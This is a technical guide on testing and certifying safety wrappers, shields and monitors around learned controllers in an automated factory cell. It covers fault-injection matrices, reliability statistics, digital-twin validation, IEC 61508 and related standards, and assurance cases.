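| An aisle grant arrives late or twice | Delays of 0.1 to 10 s | The aisle never holds two vehicles |
| V2's position sensor freezes | V2 standing, driving and braking | The cell controller treats V2's position as unknown |
| The person leaves the bench | Arm at top speed with its heaviest part | The arm is still within 0.5 s |
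| An order for 8 kg parts arrives | Before and during production | The dispatcher rejects it |
| A pallet blocks the aisle and V1 misses one braking command | Each step of V1's approach | V1 stops before the pallet |
| The buffer fails and V1 breaks down at the handover point | Either fault first, up to five minutes apart | The arm holds and waits for a technician |
| The cell controller restarts while V1's release message is late | Before, during and after the crossing | V2 gets no grant until sensors have located both vehicles |

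Ten single faults form 45 pairs. If either fault can come first and the second follows after one of five delays, the pairs need 450 tests. At three minutes each, these would take about 23 hours on a hardware rig, which is feasible. Triples quickly become too numerous to test in full, so the engineer has to select them by their likely consequences. Some combinations should stay out of the training data, because a policy can learn to handle a fixed list of combinations and still fail on others.

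### Faults in the wrapper itself

The wrapper can also fail, and it is likely to do so when control changes hands. Suppose one job token is left. The learned dispatcher commands a start, and a monitor switches to the fixed rule before the PLC has confirmed it. If the software wrongly returns the token because the confirmation is missing, the fixed rule uses it to start another job. The cell then has three started jobs, one more than its limit of two, and can deadlock. To look for such errors, the engineer triggers the switch in separate tests before the command is sent, while it is on the network, and after the PLC has acted on it. In a second series of tests, the engineer restarts the decision module at the same three points.

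The policy and monitor may also fail together. If commands, sensor data and alarms all pass through one network device, its failure stops all of them. A monitor that raises an alarm only after a bad reading will then raise none. On the hardware rig, the engineer can cut power to this device for 50 ms to 10 s. V1 should brake when the decision module's regular signal stops, and the arm's safety stop should keep working because it doesn't use this network. Short outages deserve as much attention as long ones because delayed commands may arrive in a burst when the network returns, and the vehicles have to discard them.

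A policy trained behind a shield may learn to rely on it, as the pendulum policies of Phan and colleagues did when they trained only on corrected commands. Violations stay at zero while the shield works, so the engineer also has to count the proposals it blocks. If a software error lets one unsafe proposal in 100,000 through, a policy that makes two unsafe proposals a day will have one get through about every 137 years, while a policy that makes 200 a day will have one get through about every 500 days.

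### What to measure, with the wrapper on and off

A violation is a breach of one of the cell's written requirements. An intervention is missed if the wrapper should have acted but did not, and needless if the wrapper acted although the policy's command was safe. Recovery time runs from the start of the disruption until the cell returns to normal production. Lost throughput is the reduction in output caused by the wrapper.

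Needless interventions are hard to identify. If V1 brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers the same problem for a road vehicle's safety monitor. Later sensor data usually show whether the monitor was right to let the vehicle continue, but judging an intervention requires reconstructing the run without it. Such reconstructions depend on a model and may be inconclusive, and the paper's statistics do not include this uncertainty.

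In simulation, the engineer can simply run each trial twice with the same random events. Here is an invented result for 1,000 disruption trials:

| Measure | Wrapper off | Wrapper on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials with a violation | 40 | 3 |
| Trials with a necessary, successful intervention | – | 38 |
| Trials with a missed intervention | – | 2 |
| Trials with a needless intervention | – | 100 |
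| Median recovery time | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Parts per hour, in trials that were safe both ways | 12.0 | 11.1 |

The wrapper failed to prevent violations in two of the 40 dangerous trials. The third violation occurred when V1 braked needlessly and V2 ran into it. That trial was safe without the wrapper, which the right-hand column alone does not show. The wrapper also reduced throughput by 7.5%.

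If the left-hand column had shown no violations, the disruptions would have been too mild to test the wrapper, and a zero in the right-hand column would have meant very little. One trial that never recovers hardly changes the median recovery time, so permanent jams need to be counted separately.

Trials with the wrapper off belong in simulation or on a rig with a simulated plant. On the factory floor, the conventional safety functions stay on in every test.

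### How much failure-free testing is enough

If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. A failure-free test rules out a given rate with 95% confidence if this probability is at most 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

Showing that the failure rate is no more than one per million hours, the upper end of the PL d range, takes about 3 million representative hours without a failure. One cell would need 342 years to accumulate them, and a hundred identical cells would need almost three and a half years, during which nobody could change the policy. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 million hours.

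Counting disruptions instead of hours looks more promising. If each disruption leads to a failure with probability $p$, then $n$ failure-free trials support a limit on $p$ when

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

For $p = 0.1\%$, $n$ is about 3,000. Running that many trials is feasible, but a cell with five disruptions a day could still fail almost twice a year. If the cell fails only during disruptions, demonstrating a rate of one failure per million hours would require about 620,000 failure-free trials.

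The trials also have to be representative and independent. The disruption matrix is neither, because it includes rare pairs as often as everyday faults. For a statistical claim, the engineer has to sample disruptions at random according to how often they occur in the plant. If 3,000 trials come from 100 scenarios, each run from 30 slightly different starting positions, they may provide little more evidence than 100 trials, which support a limit no lower than about 3%.

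Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long such testing would take for aircraft. If a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failure per ten-hour mission, testers would wait on average more than a million years to see one failure in a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A factory target of one failure per million hours falls in their "moderate" band, which is easier to test but still very hard.

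Repairing faults during testing and extrapolating the improvement is not enough to demonstrate very high reliability. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) present data from a command and control system whose mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 time units during testing. Reaching the first value took a test time 22 times as long as that value, and reaching the second took a test time 70 times as long as the second value. They also warn that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce reliability. Repairing a learned policy often means retraining it, which can change its behaviour everywhere.

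Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that a computer can test much faster than real time. The dispatcher may qualify. At one decision a minute, 3 million hours contain 180 million decisions. If each takes a tenth of a second to simulate and check, one computer needs 208 days and 100 computers need about two. But the results would apply only to the dispatcher in the simulator, and checking whether each decision was right may take longer than making it. The arm policy issues many commands per second, so simulation saves much less time.

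For limited release, Littlewood and Strigini give a useful rule. An observer who has no evidence except a failure-free period $t_0$ should put the probability of surviving a further time $t$ at

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 200 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 200 failure-free hours but only a 10% chance of another 1,800, so it makes sense to extend a release in small steps. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

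### Why the failure rates of two safeguards cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose the policy makes a dangerous proposal in one situation in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in a million and would save a lot of testing, but the result is correct only if the errors are independent.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that the failures of two components are often not independent, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose glare on the floor makes 1% of situations hard. The policy and the monitor each fail in 10% of these, independently of each other, and never elsewhere. Each then fails in one situation in 1,000, and both fail together in one in 10,000. Multiplying their overall failure rates would give one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 100.

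Testing can rarely show whether a learned controller and its shield fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider separately written versions of a program that each fail with a probability of $10^{-5}$ per hour. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in $10^{10}$ hours. If they instead failed together once in $10^7$ hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and simultaneous failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions failed independently. A neural network and a shield differ more than two programs written from the same specification, but they may still use the same scanner, so a scanner fault could affect both.

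### Simulating rare failures

Ordinary simulation spends nearly all its time on uneventful runs. Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more frequent and then corrects for this. If $f$ is the real probability of a run $x_i$, $g$ its probability in the altered simulation, and $I(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

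Suppose V1 hits a pallet only if it misses three braking commands in a row, and each miss independently has a probability of 1%. The collision probability is then one in a million, so a thousand ordinary runs would almost certainly contain no collision. If the engineer raises the miss probability to 50%, about 125 of 1,000 runs end in a collision. Weighting each collision by $(0.01/0.5)^3$, or 8 in a million, brings the average over all runs back to one in a million. The standard error is about 8% of that estimate. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 143 million runs for the same precision.

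The engineer also has to choose which probabilities to raise. The cross-entropy method does this by running a batch, keeping the runs that came closest to failure, adjusting the probabilities to make such runs more common, and repeating. It can concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another. The estimate is then too low, and the error isn't visible in the output.

A wrong model can cause an even larger error. If a loose connector causes the misses, each miss may make the next 50% likely. The true collision probability is then $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.5$, or one in 400, 2,500 times the estimate. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have used importance sampling and cross-entropy methods to test complete automated vehicles, but that such approaches typically need validated models or very detailed data.

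### Conservative Bayesian estimates

Bayesian inference can combine test results with other evidence. It starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with each result. Claims of very high reliability require a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after 1,000 failure-free hours, an assessor can expect a median time to failure of a million hours only if they essentially believed it before the test.

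Conservative Bayesian inference requires only partial prior beliefs from the assessor, not a full prior distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure from some unsafe state is below 0.001. The software considers every prior consistent with such statements and reports the least favourable result. The paper uses these estimates as failure probabilities in model checking when the recorded runs contain no catastrophic failures.

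Conservative assessment can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many demands (occasions on which the software has to act) would support a 99% probability of handling the next 46. With a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. Their conservative calculation keeps only the probability that this prior assigns to each of three ranges, and in one case it requires 46,861 demands without a failure. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

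Earlier work found that, after a repair, keeping the old failure in the count is more cautious than starting again from zero. Engineers who retrain a policy after a failed trial will be tempted to restart the count.

Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper adds a reason to keep detailed logs. It compares records that separate missed from needless interventions with records that list only "failures". The distinction makes no difference until a failure occurs. After a single failure, the detailed analysis can require about a thousand times as much additional failure-free operation, and with the weakest prior knowledge no amount is enough. The calculation assumes an extremely strict target, about one error in ten billion decisions, so the factor of a thousand will not carry over to a factory. Still, merging the two kinds of error in a log can make a wrapper look better than the evidence allows. If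 the types are lost, the paper recommends calculating the result for every possible split and using the lowest.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses dependence between trials, and the 2026 paper calculates an example. If the assessor has any doubt that the outcomes are independent, conservative confidence first rises with failure-free operation and later falls towards zero. A very long period without failures could mean that the software is reliable, or that conditions have stayed easy. For the example cell, a month of identical orders should therefore count as much weaker evidence than a month with the usual mix.

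### Experiments on learned production control

The simulations by He and colleagues cover the widest mix of production disruptions. Times to failure and repair times followed exponential distributions, and each cancellation removed one job. On the first 20 of the 36 plants, the learned scheduler's average makespan was 11.4% shorter than with first-in, first-out dispatching and 10.5% shorter than with a greedy rule. On the other 16, which have more lines and more types of resource, the average improvement was 9.4%.

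The consistency is impressive, but He and colleagues chose their training settings in preliminary tests on these same plants, so the gain on a new plant may be smaller. They also tested removing parts of the reward one at a time, but this does not isolate the contribution of the action mask.

Agrawal and colleagues varied the robots' starting positions between runs of their shop-floor simulation, but always froze the same machine and the same robot. They also introduced both failures and the variation in processing times together, so nobody can tell which of the three reduced throughput most. A disruption matrix would first test each one alone.

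The Intel simulation by Jang and colleagues is still the best evidence on changed demand. It also comes closest to a comparison with the wrapper on and off, because the team removed the hand-written override rule and measured the difference. Wan and colleagues ran their scheduler in a real factory, but only for one short order. Römer and colleagues and Jäger and colleagues used physical robots, each to test one protective mechanism. None of these four studies tested a complete wrapper in a plant, with mask, shield, monitors and fallback working together.

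### The gap between digital twin and plant

Most of the 3,000 disruption trials would have to run in a digital twin, a simulation of one particular plant that engineers keep up to date with data from that plant. The value of these trials therefore depends on how closely the twin matches the cell.

The obvious way to check the twin is to run it on a recorded shift that was not used to tune it and compare the results with the recording. The times of individual events are a better basis for comparison than total output, where errors can cancel out. Even then, the recording only covers what the old controller did, so it cannot show how the plant would have responded if the learned dispatcher had picked a different job.

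Safety also depends more on extremes than on averages. A twin can match V1's average braking distance of 0.9 m and still miss the one stop in 50 that takes 1.2 m. About 300 measured stops, all within the limit, support the claim that fewer than 1% exceed it. At 500 trips a day with one stop each, 1% would still be five long stops a day, so V1 also needs a margin in its braking distance.

A twin can also have the same errors as the wrapper. Jäger and colleagues' simulation used the same equations as the safety proof, so it could not show how far the real robot would stray. Engineers should therefore build the test simulator separately from the shield's model, and compare both with how the real cell behaves under deliberate faults. With the aisle closed to people, for example, a technician can disconnect V1's radio halfway through and check whether V1 stops where the twin predicted.

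The results hold only for conditions in which someone has compared the twin with the plant. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that testers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict it in another. A retrained policy can create a new environment by itself, for instance by sending V1 out with heavier loads. If the braking measurements stop at 150 kg, a simulated trial with a 200 kg load should not count towards the 3,000 trials.

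## Assembling the functional safety evidence

Even 3,000 failure-free trials alone fall far short of demonstrating PL d. Functional safety standards therefore combine calculated failure rates for the hardware, controls on how people specify and write the software, and tests of the finished function. In the example cell, the stop that protects the person at the bench needs all three. The aisle shield is not a safety function, but engineers can apply many of the same methods to it.

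### What the three standards ask for

ISO 13849-1 grades machine controls by PL and also covers hydraulic and pneumatic parts. IEC 62061 also covers machinery but uses SIL. According to IEC's catalogue entry, the version published in March 2026 covers groups of machines working together in a coordinated way, such as the cell, but not the design of complex programmable subsystems. Manufacturers of those subsystems usually work to the general standard, IEC 61508. An integrator who buys a safety PLC and programs it can follow either machinery standard. A team that builds its own shield computer into a safety function takes on the manufacturer's role and needs IEC 61508.

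All three standards require the designer to control random hardware failures, avoid systematic failures and validate the result. A contact that welds shut is a random failure. Manufacturers can estimate how often this will happen, but nobody can predict when. ISO/IEC defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation. A wrong stopping distance in the specification is one such cause. Running the same program on two redundant computers doesn't help, because both contain the error.

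Nobody can calculate a failure rate for a wrong specification either, so the standards prescribe working methods instead. IEC 61508 grades the result as a systematic capability (SC) from 1 to 4. A controller with hardware good enough for SIL 3 but software that reaches only SC 2 supports at most SIL 2 on its own. Engineers often confuse SIL with SC. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the catalogue entry for Part 1 of the coming third edition, lists a clearer distinction between the two among the edition's changes. The new edition also sets levels of independence for assessors. The engineer who wrote the shield's model should not be the only person who approves it.

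Validation compares the installed function with its safety requirements specification. For the arm, a technician measures the stopping time with the heaviest part, triggers the scanner in every operating mode and disconnects one channel at a time to see whether the arm still stops.

### The failure rate of one safety function

The arm's stop requires PL d, which corresponds to a range from $10^{-7}$ up to, but not including, $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that prevents the stop. With invented values for the three subsystems, the calculation is:

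| Subsystem | Dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Sensor: laser scanner | $2.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Logic: safety PLC | $0.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Actuator: drive with torque cut-off, and brakes | $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Total | $4.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The rates are added because the stop fails if any of the three subsystems fails. The total is one dangerous failure in 2.5 million hours, or about 285 years, which is within the range for PL d and SIL 2. Each subsystem, including its software, must also reach PL d by itself, so a scanner rated PL c would limit the whole function to PL c regardless of the total.

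Self-tests and duplication keep the individual rates low. Suppose a single-channel drive has $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour and its self-test detects 90% of them in time to stop the arm by other means. The remaining 10% give the table's rate of $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour.

Duplication helps less than one might expect, because one cause can disable both channels. Suppose two channels each have an undetected dangerous failure rate $\lambda$ of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, a technician tests both once a year ($T$ = 8,760 hours), and 5% of failures affect both at once ($\beta = 0.05$). The rate for the pair is roughly

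$$\lambda^2 T + \beta\lambda = 0.35 \times 10^{-7} + 1.0 \times 10^{-7} = 1.35 \times 10^{-7}$$

Shared causes account for about three quarters of the total. More frequent tests would reduce only the rest. To reduce the failures from shared causes, the designer has to separate the channels, for instance with different power supplies or different technology. IEC's entry for Part 2 lists new requirements on such common cause failures.

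The total of $4.0 \times 10^{-7}$ does not include the systematic errors. The extra 0.2 s of reaction time that made the arm's 1.5 m zone too small would not change the calculated rate, because every component still works. The same is true of a shield whose model omits missed braking commands. If such a shield were part of a safety function, its computer's failure rate would add to the total, but its model and program would add nothing and would need a different kind of evidence.

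### Evidence for the shield and the rest of the wrapper

The draft scope of Part 1, which BSI, the British standards body, published for comment, notes that engineers may also use IEC 61508 for systems that protect equipment or products. For the aisle shield this is voluntary, so the plant can choose the parts worth their cost. It would be hard to defend leaving any of the following out entirely:

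- **Model validation** compares the model with the equipment. Technicians measure V1's braking distance at the highest permitted load, and engineers search the fault logs for events that the model excludes.
- **A synthesis proof** establishes that the algorithm produces a safe shield for any model of the right form.
- **An independent check** establishes that the tool did so in this case.
- **Code verification** shows that the program on the controller makes the same decisions as the generated shield.
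- **Execution-time analysis** shows that each decision arrives before its deadline.
- **Freedom from interference** means that the learned software cannot corrupt or delay the shield.

Errors can easily occur between the sensors and the shield. Suppose each grid cell in V1's model is 0.5 m long and the pallet is 1.9 m away, or 3.8 cells. The program must round this down to 3. If it rounds to the nearest whole number, the shield receives a distance of 4 and lets V1 accelerate from speed 1, which leads to a collision when the correct value is 3. The proof and the generated table are both correct, so only a test at the boundaries between cells would find the mistake.

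The action mask needs the same evidence as the shield. The engineer can test every entry in a monitor's transition table, and then test whether events reach the monitor when they should. Evidence for the fallback comes mostly from physical tests, such as braking from the edge of the recoverable set.

### Checking a generated shield

Checking a shield is much easier than computing one. The synthesis tool has to find the winning region $W$ by repeated passes through the model. A checker receives $W$ and the permitted actions $\rho(s)$, and confirms in a single pass that:

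1. the initial state is in $W$, and no unsafe state is,
2. every state in $W$ has at least one permitted action, and
3. every possible outcome of every permitted action is in $W$.

If all three conditions hold, the system never leaves $W$, regardless of how the synthesis tool produced the shield. In the pallet example, suppose a software error lets V1 accelerate from speed 1 at distance 3. This leads to distance 1 at speed 2, which is not in $W$, so the third condition fails and the checker rejects the shield. The driving model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues has 1.1 million combinations. Checking a version without delay, with three commands and two outcomes for each, would need about 6.6 million look-ups, which an ordinary computer does in seconds.

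The checker cannot find an error in the model if it relies on that model itself, so a second engineer should write the checker's transition rules from the equipment's documentation, without copying the first engineer's code. The checker accepts a shield that keeps V1 parked, so engineers need a separate test to confirm that parts still get delivered.

### When the synthesis tool needs qualification

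IEC 61508 classifies software development tools by the damage an error could do. A text editor is in class T1 because its errors do not reach the machine unnoticed. A T2 tool supports tests or checks, so it can fail to reveal an error but cannot create one. A T3 tool produces output that becomes part of the running program. Compilers are T3 tools, and so is a shield generator whose output runs in a safety function.

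For a T3 tool, the 2010 edition requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or, if there is none, effective measures to control the failures that errors in the tool could cause. An academic shield generator will rarely come with this evidence, but the checker can be such a measure, and reviewing its few hundred lines of code is far easier than reviewing a synthesis tool. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3, which covers software, has a mandatory annex on confidence in these tools, including how to classify them by their use.

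Whether the shield generator needs qualification depends more on how engineers use the shield than on the tool itself. If they apply the shield only in simulation, to speed up training, the generator needs no qualification because nothing the shield produces reaches the cell. If the shield runs on ordinary hardware outside any safety function, as in the aisle, the standard does not require qualification, but the check takes little enough effort to do anyway.

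The checker is itself a program, so somebody has to review it too. IEC's draft definitions call verification "direct" if it does not depend on any other software tool and "indirect" if it does, so verification with the checker is indirect. The core of the aisle contract is small enough to verify directly on paper. Each vehicle is inside or outside, and V1, V2 or neither holds the claim, which gives 12 combinations. Only five satisfy all the promises, and an engineer can follow every step from each of them. Late messages, restarts and breakdowns add so many combinations that the checker becomes necessary.

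### Running the shield on a safety PLC

Moving the aisle shield to the safety PLC would protect it from faults in the cell controller, but it would also bring new demands.

The program must finish within a fixed cycle every time. Measurements show only the longest time observed, so engineers also analyse the longest path through the program. A look-up table suits this analysis because every state takes about the same number of steps, whereas an optimiser is unsuitable because its running time depends on the problem it receives. The slowest decision in Jäger and colleagues' tests took almost 140 times as long as the average one.

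Memory can also be a constraint. A table for 1.1 million states and three commands needs at least 3.3 million bits, or about 0.4 megabytes, which may be too much alongside the rest of a safety program. The engineer can often replace the table with a few thresholds, as in the pallet example. This conversion can introduce errors, so the checker should test the final thresholds as well as the original table. The draft of Part 3 includes guidance for systems whose behaviour depends on configured data. This clearly includes shield tables, since a wrong entry can do as much damage as a wrong line of code.

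The inputs are likely to be the largest cost. If a safety PLC receives V1's position from ordinary navigation software, its output can be wrong even when the PLC works correctly. A shield that claimed PL d would therefore need position sensing and communication of the same quality. The communication can use the plant's ordinary network as a "black channel", in which the safety devices at each end add sequence numbers, time limits and checksums so that they can detect lost, late or altered messages themselves. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a guide by the consultancy Gofore, reports that the third edition of IEC 61508 brings in this approach from separate standards.

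If the learned policies and the shield share a computer, the engineer has to keep them apart in memory and in time, which the draft of Part 3 calls spatial and temporal independence. The policy must not be able to write to the shield's memory, and the shield must receive its processor time even when the policy is stuck in an endless loop. Engineers can provoke both faults on the hardware rig. They should also make the policy send thousands of aisle requests a second, because a policy can delay the shield through its permitted interface too. Most of this evidence is simpler when the policies and the shield run on separate computers.

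### The AI provisions in October 2026

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still the current one. The third edition is close to publication, but the technical specifications that would support its AI provisions are further behind:

- For Part 1, IEC's entry gives 13 November 2026 as the date on which the final vote closes. Part 2 has the same date, as does Part 7, which revises the annex on components proven in use.
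- For Part 3, IEC's entry records the registration of the final draft on 1 June 2026 and forecasts its circulation for 24 August.
- ISO/IEC TS 22440 is to contain requirements, guidance and examples for AI in functional safety. ISO/IEC's entry for its third part, the examples, shows a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition of IEC 61508. Belliardi (2026), in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, listed all three parts of 22440 as still in progress in May. Belliardi is secretary of the responsible IEC committee but was giving personal opinions. The same slides list a published specification, IEC TS 61508-3-2, on using mathematical and logical techniques to establish exact properties of software, which should help a team that wants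 to present a shield proof. IEC has also begun a series on industrial multi-agent systems, IEC 63718.

The new edition divides AI software into technology classes that come from the technical report TR 5469. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of that report, defines them by what engineers can demonstrate:

- Class I software can meet existing functional safety standards. A linear function whose parameters an engineer chose by hand may qualify.
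- Class II software cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III software cannot meet them, and no known methods close the gap.

One product can contain components of different classes. The libraries that execute a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

According to BSI's published draft scope, Part 1 applies to Class I, and to Class II in combination with TS 22440. The concept of SIL can apply to the hardware that executes any of the classes, but running a neural network on a SIL 2 computer does not make the network itself SIL 2. BSI's text for Part 3 is worded differently, is partly garbled, and appears to include Class III, so engineers should wait for the published version rather than rely on either draft.

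The consequences also depend on the usage levels introduced earlier, which might apply to the example cell like this:

| Component | Likely usage level | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network that detects people and triggers the arm's stop | A | It performs part of the safety function |
| Learned tool that helps to write the safety PLC's program | B | It acts only during development |
| Arm policy | C | It changes how often the stop has to act |
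| Learned detector of unfamiliar inputs | C | It reduces risk further, but protection does not depend on it |
| Policy that can no longer affect the safety function in any way | D | Segregation and limits on its behaviour prevent it |

Level C is more restrictive than level D. At level D, existing risk reduction concepts are enough for every class, and the report allows the AI to keep learning during operation. At level C, the report allows only offline learning, sets additional requirements for Class II, and identifies no adequate set for Class III. A neural network can therefore lack a recognised route even if it does not interact with the emergency stop.

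The designer can make the policy's behaviour irrelevant to the safety function by keeping the stop independent of the policy, choosing an architecture that tolerates any demand rate, and letting ordinary software enforce the limits on products and on work sent to the bench. An assessor may then accept level D, although the report presents its scheme only as an example. Retraining should still happen offline, since the report warns of behaviour drifting from what developers tested.

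Even then, the new specifications would apply to the policy, because the scope of ISO/IEC TS 22440-1 includes non-AI safety functions that keep an AI system safe, which is the arrangement in the cell.

### An assurance case for the shared aisle

These pieces of evidence need an argument that connects them. TR 5469 suggests an assurance case for the overall acceptance argument. For the aisle, the main claim is that V1 and V2 are never inside together while the cell operates within its stated limits. It depends on six narrower claims:

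| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The requirement covers the hazard | STPA of the two vehicles and the cell controller | A gate keeps other vehicles out | Somebody leaves the gate open for a rented forklift |
| 2. The model includes every relevant behaviour | Braking tests, fault logs, deliberate faults in the closed aisle | Dry floor, load up to 200 kg | The brakes of a waiting vehicle fail, and it rolls in without the claim |
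| 3. In the model, the contract prevents a meeting | Certification of the contract and an independent check | The checker's rules are correct | Both engineers misread the same document |
| 4. The installed software follows the contract | Code review, and a test of every state and of the boundaries between them | The tested version is the installed one | A position error moves V1 across a boundary |
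| 5. The learned policies cannot bypass or delay the shield | Interface tests, overload tests, execution-time analysis | Vehicles accept commands only through the shield | A maintenance mode opens another path |
| 6. The vehicles stop in time if an assumption fails | Fault injection on the rig and in the plant | Monitors receive independent data | One network fault disables the monitor and delays the stop |

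Claim 2 is in doubt because the aisle contract does not cover the brake failure, and further proof about the shield would not resolve that doubt. The plant could fit brakes that close by spring force when power fails, which would make the failure much less likely, or it could exclude the failure from the main claim and rely on the vehicles' scanners. Either option is acceptable if the assurance case states it openly.

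The table does not include the policies' accuracy because the contract has to hold for any request they make. Retraining therefore leaves claims 3 and 4 intact as long as the interface stays the same. It can still affect claim 2, for example if the new dispatcher loads V1 more heavily. Pedestrian safety needs a separate argument based on the scanners.

### Arguing about a learned component with AMLAS

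Sometimes a claim does depend on what a policy has learned. Suppose the designers kept an arm stop that tolerates only one demand per hour. The arm policy would then need evidence that it does not trigger more. AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, organises such evidence in six stages. For the arm policy they would be:

1. **Scope.** The engineer takes a requirement from the system's hazard analysis, here at most one protective stop per hour, and describes where and how the arm works.
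2. **Requirements for the learned component.** The limit becomes something testable, such as how far the arm keeps from the bench for every permitted product, including after a machine failure.
3. **Data.** The engineer justifies that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the arm policy, this means the simulated experience, which must include the disruptions.
4. **Learning.** The team records the algorithm, the reward and the settings, and explains why it chose this policy among those it trained.
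5. **Verification.** People who did not train the policy test it on products and disruptions that were absent from training.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the policy in the cell and adds a monitor that counts the stops and switches to a fallback if there are too many.

Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. The team can therefore trace a weak test result to a particular requirement or data set, so it knows what to repair.

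AMLAS addresses supervised learning, where engineers collect labelled examples before training. A policy that learns by trial and error generates its own data, and changing the reward changes which situations it visits. The third and fourth stages, data management and model learning, therefore overlap. York researchers published an adaptation for reinforcement learning, AMLAS-RL, in 2025. Neither version supplies a failure rate, and it is simpler to design the cell's stop so that the policy doesn't need one.

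### Objections to assurance cases

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has objected that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend, through confirmation bias, to find supporting evidence and overlook the rest. The best-known example is the safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft, one of which was lost in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that many of the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

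Defenders reply that the fault lay in how people wrote the case, and that a good case makes such assumptions easier to attack. This is only partly convincing, since a method that works only for unbiased authors is flawed. A better reply is to change the procedure so that the team writes down the strongest doubt about each claim before collecting evidence, and asks an independent reviewer to defeat the argument. A reviewer who looks for ways both vehicles could enter the aisle will probably find the failed brake sooner than one who checks whether every box has a document attached.

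Another objection is that nobody has shown in controlled comparisons that assurance cases make systems safer. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to many other safety practices. The evidence for assurance cases is mostly professional experience, which is a reason to keep them short and put the effort into tests that could prove a claim wrong.

Numerical statements of confidence deserve particular suspicion. If the engineers are 95% confident in each of the six aisle claims, their confidence that all six are true could be anywhere from 70% to 95%, depending on how the possible errors overlap. A single figure for the whole case would hide this range and the fact that the six values were judgements.

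### What a certificate covers

According to IEC's draft definitions, IEC does not attest conformity itself and leaves this to independent certification bodies. Gofore explains that these bodies often assess components developed to IEC 61508 so that manufacturers can reuse the components in different industries. Manufacturers of laser scanners and safety PLCs commonly publish the resulting certificates but usually keep the assessor's detailed report confidential.

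A certificate for a safety PLC typically names the hardware and firmware versions, the standards and their editions, and the highest SIL or PL that the device can support. It applies only under the conditions in the manufacturer's safety manual. It does not cover the program that the integrator writes, so loading an aisle shield onto a certified PLC does not certify the shield. More generally, under the draft scope of Part 1, engineers can apply the standard to part of a safety function, but this does not give that part a final SIL.

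A supplier who offers a "certified" AI controller should therefore show which component the certificate covers. If it covers only the robot's stop function or the computer, the learned policy and its shield still need all the evidence described here.
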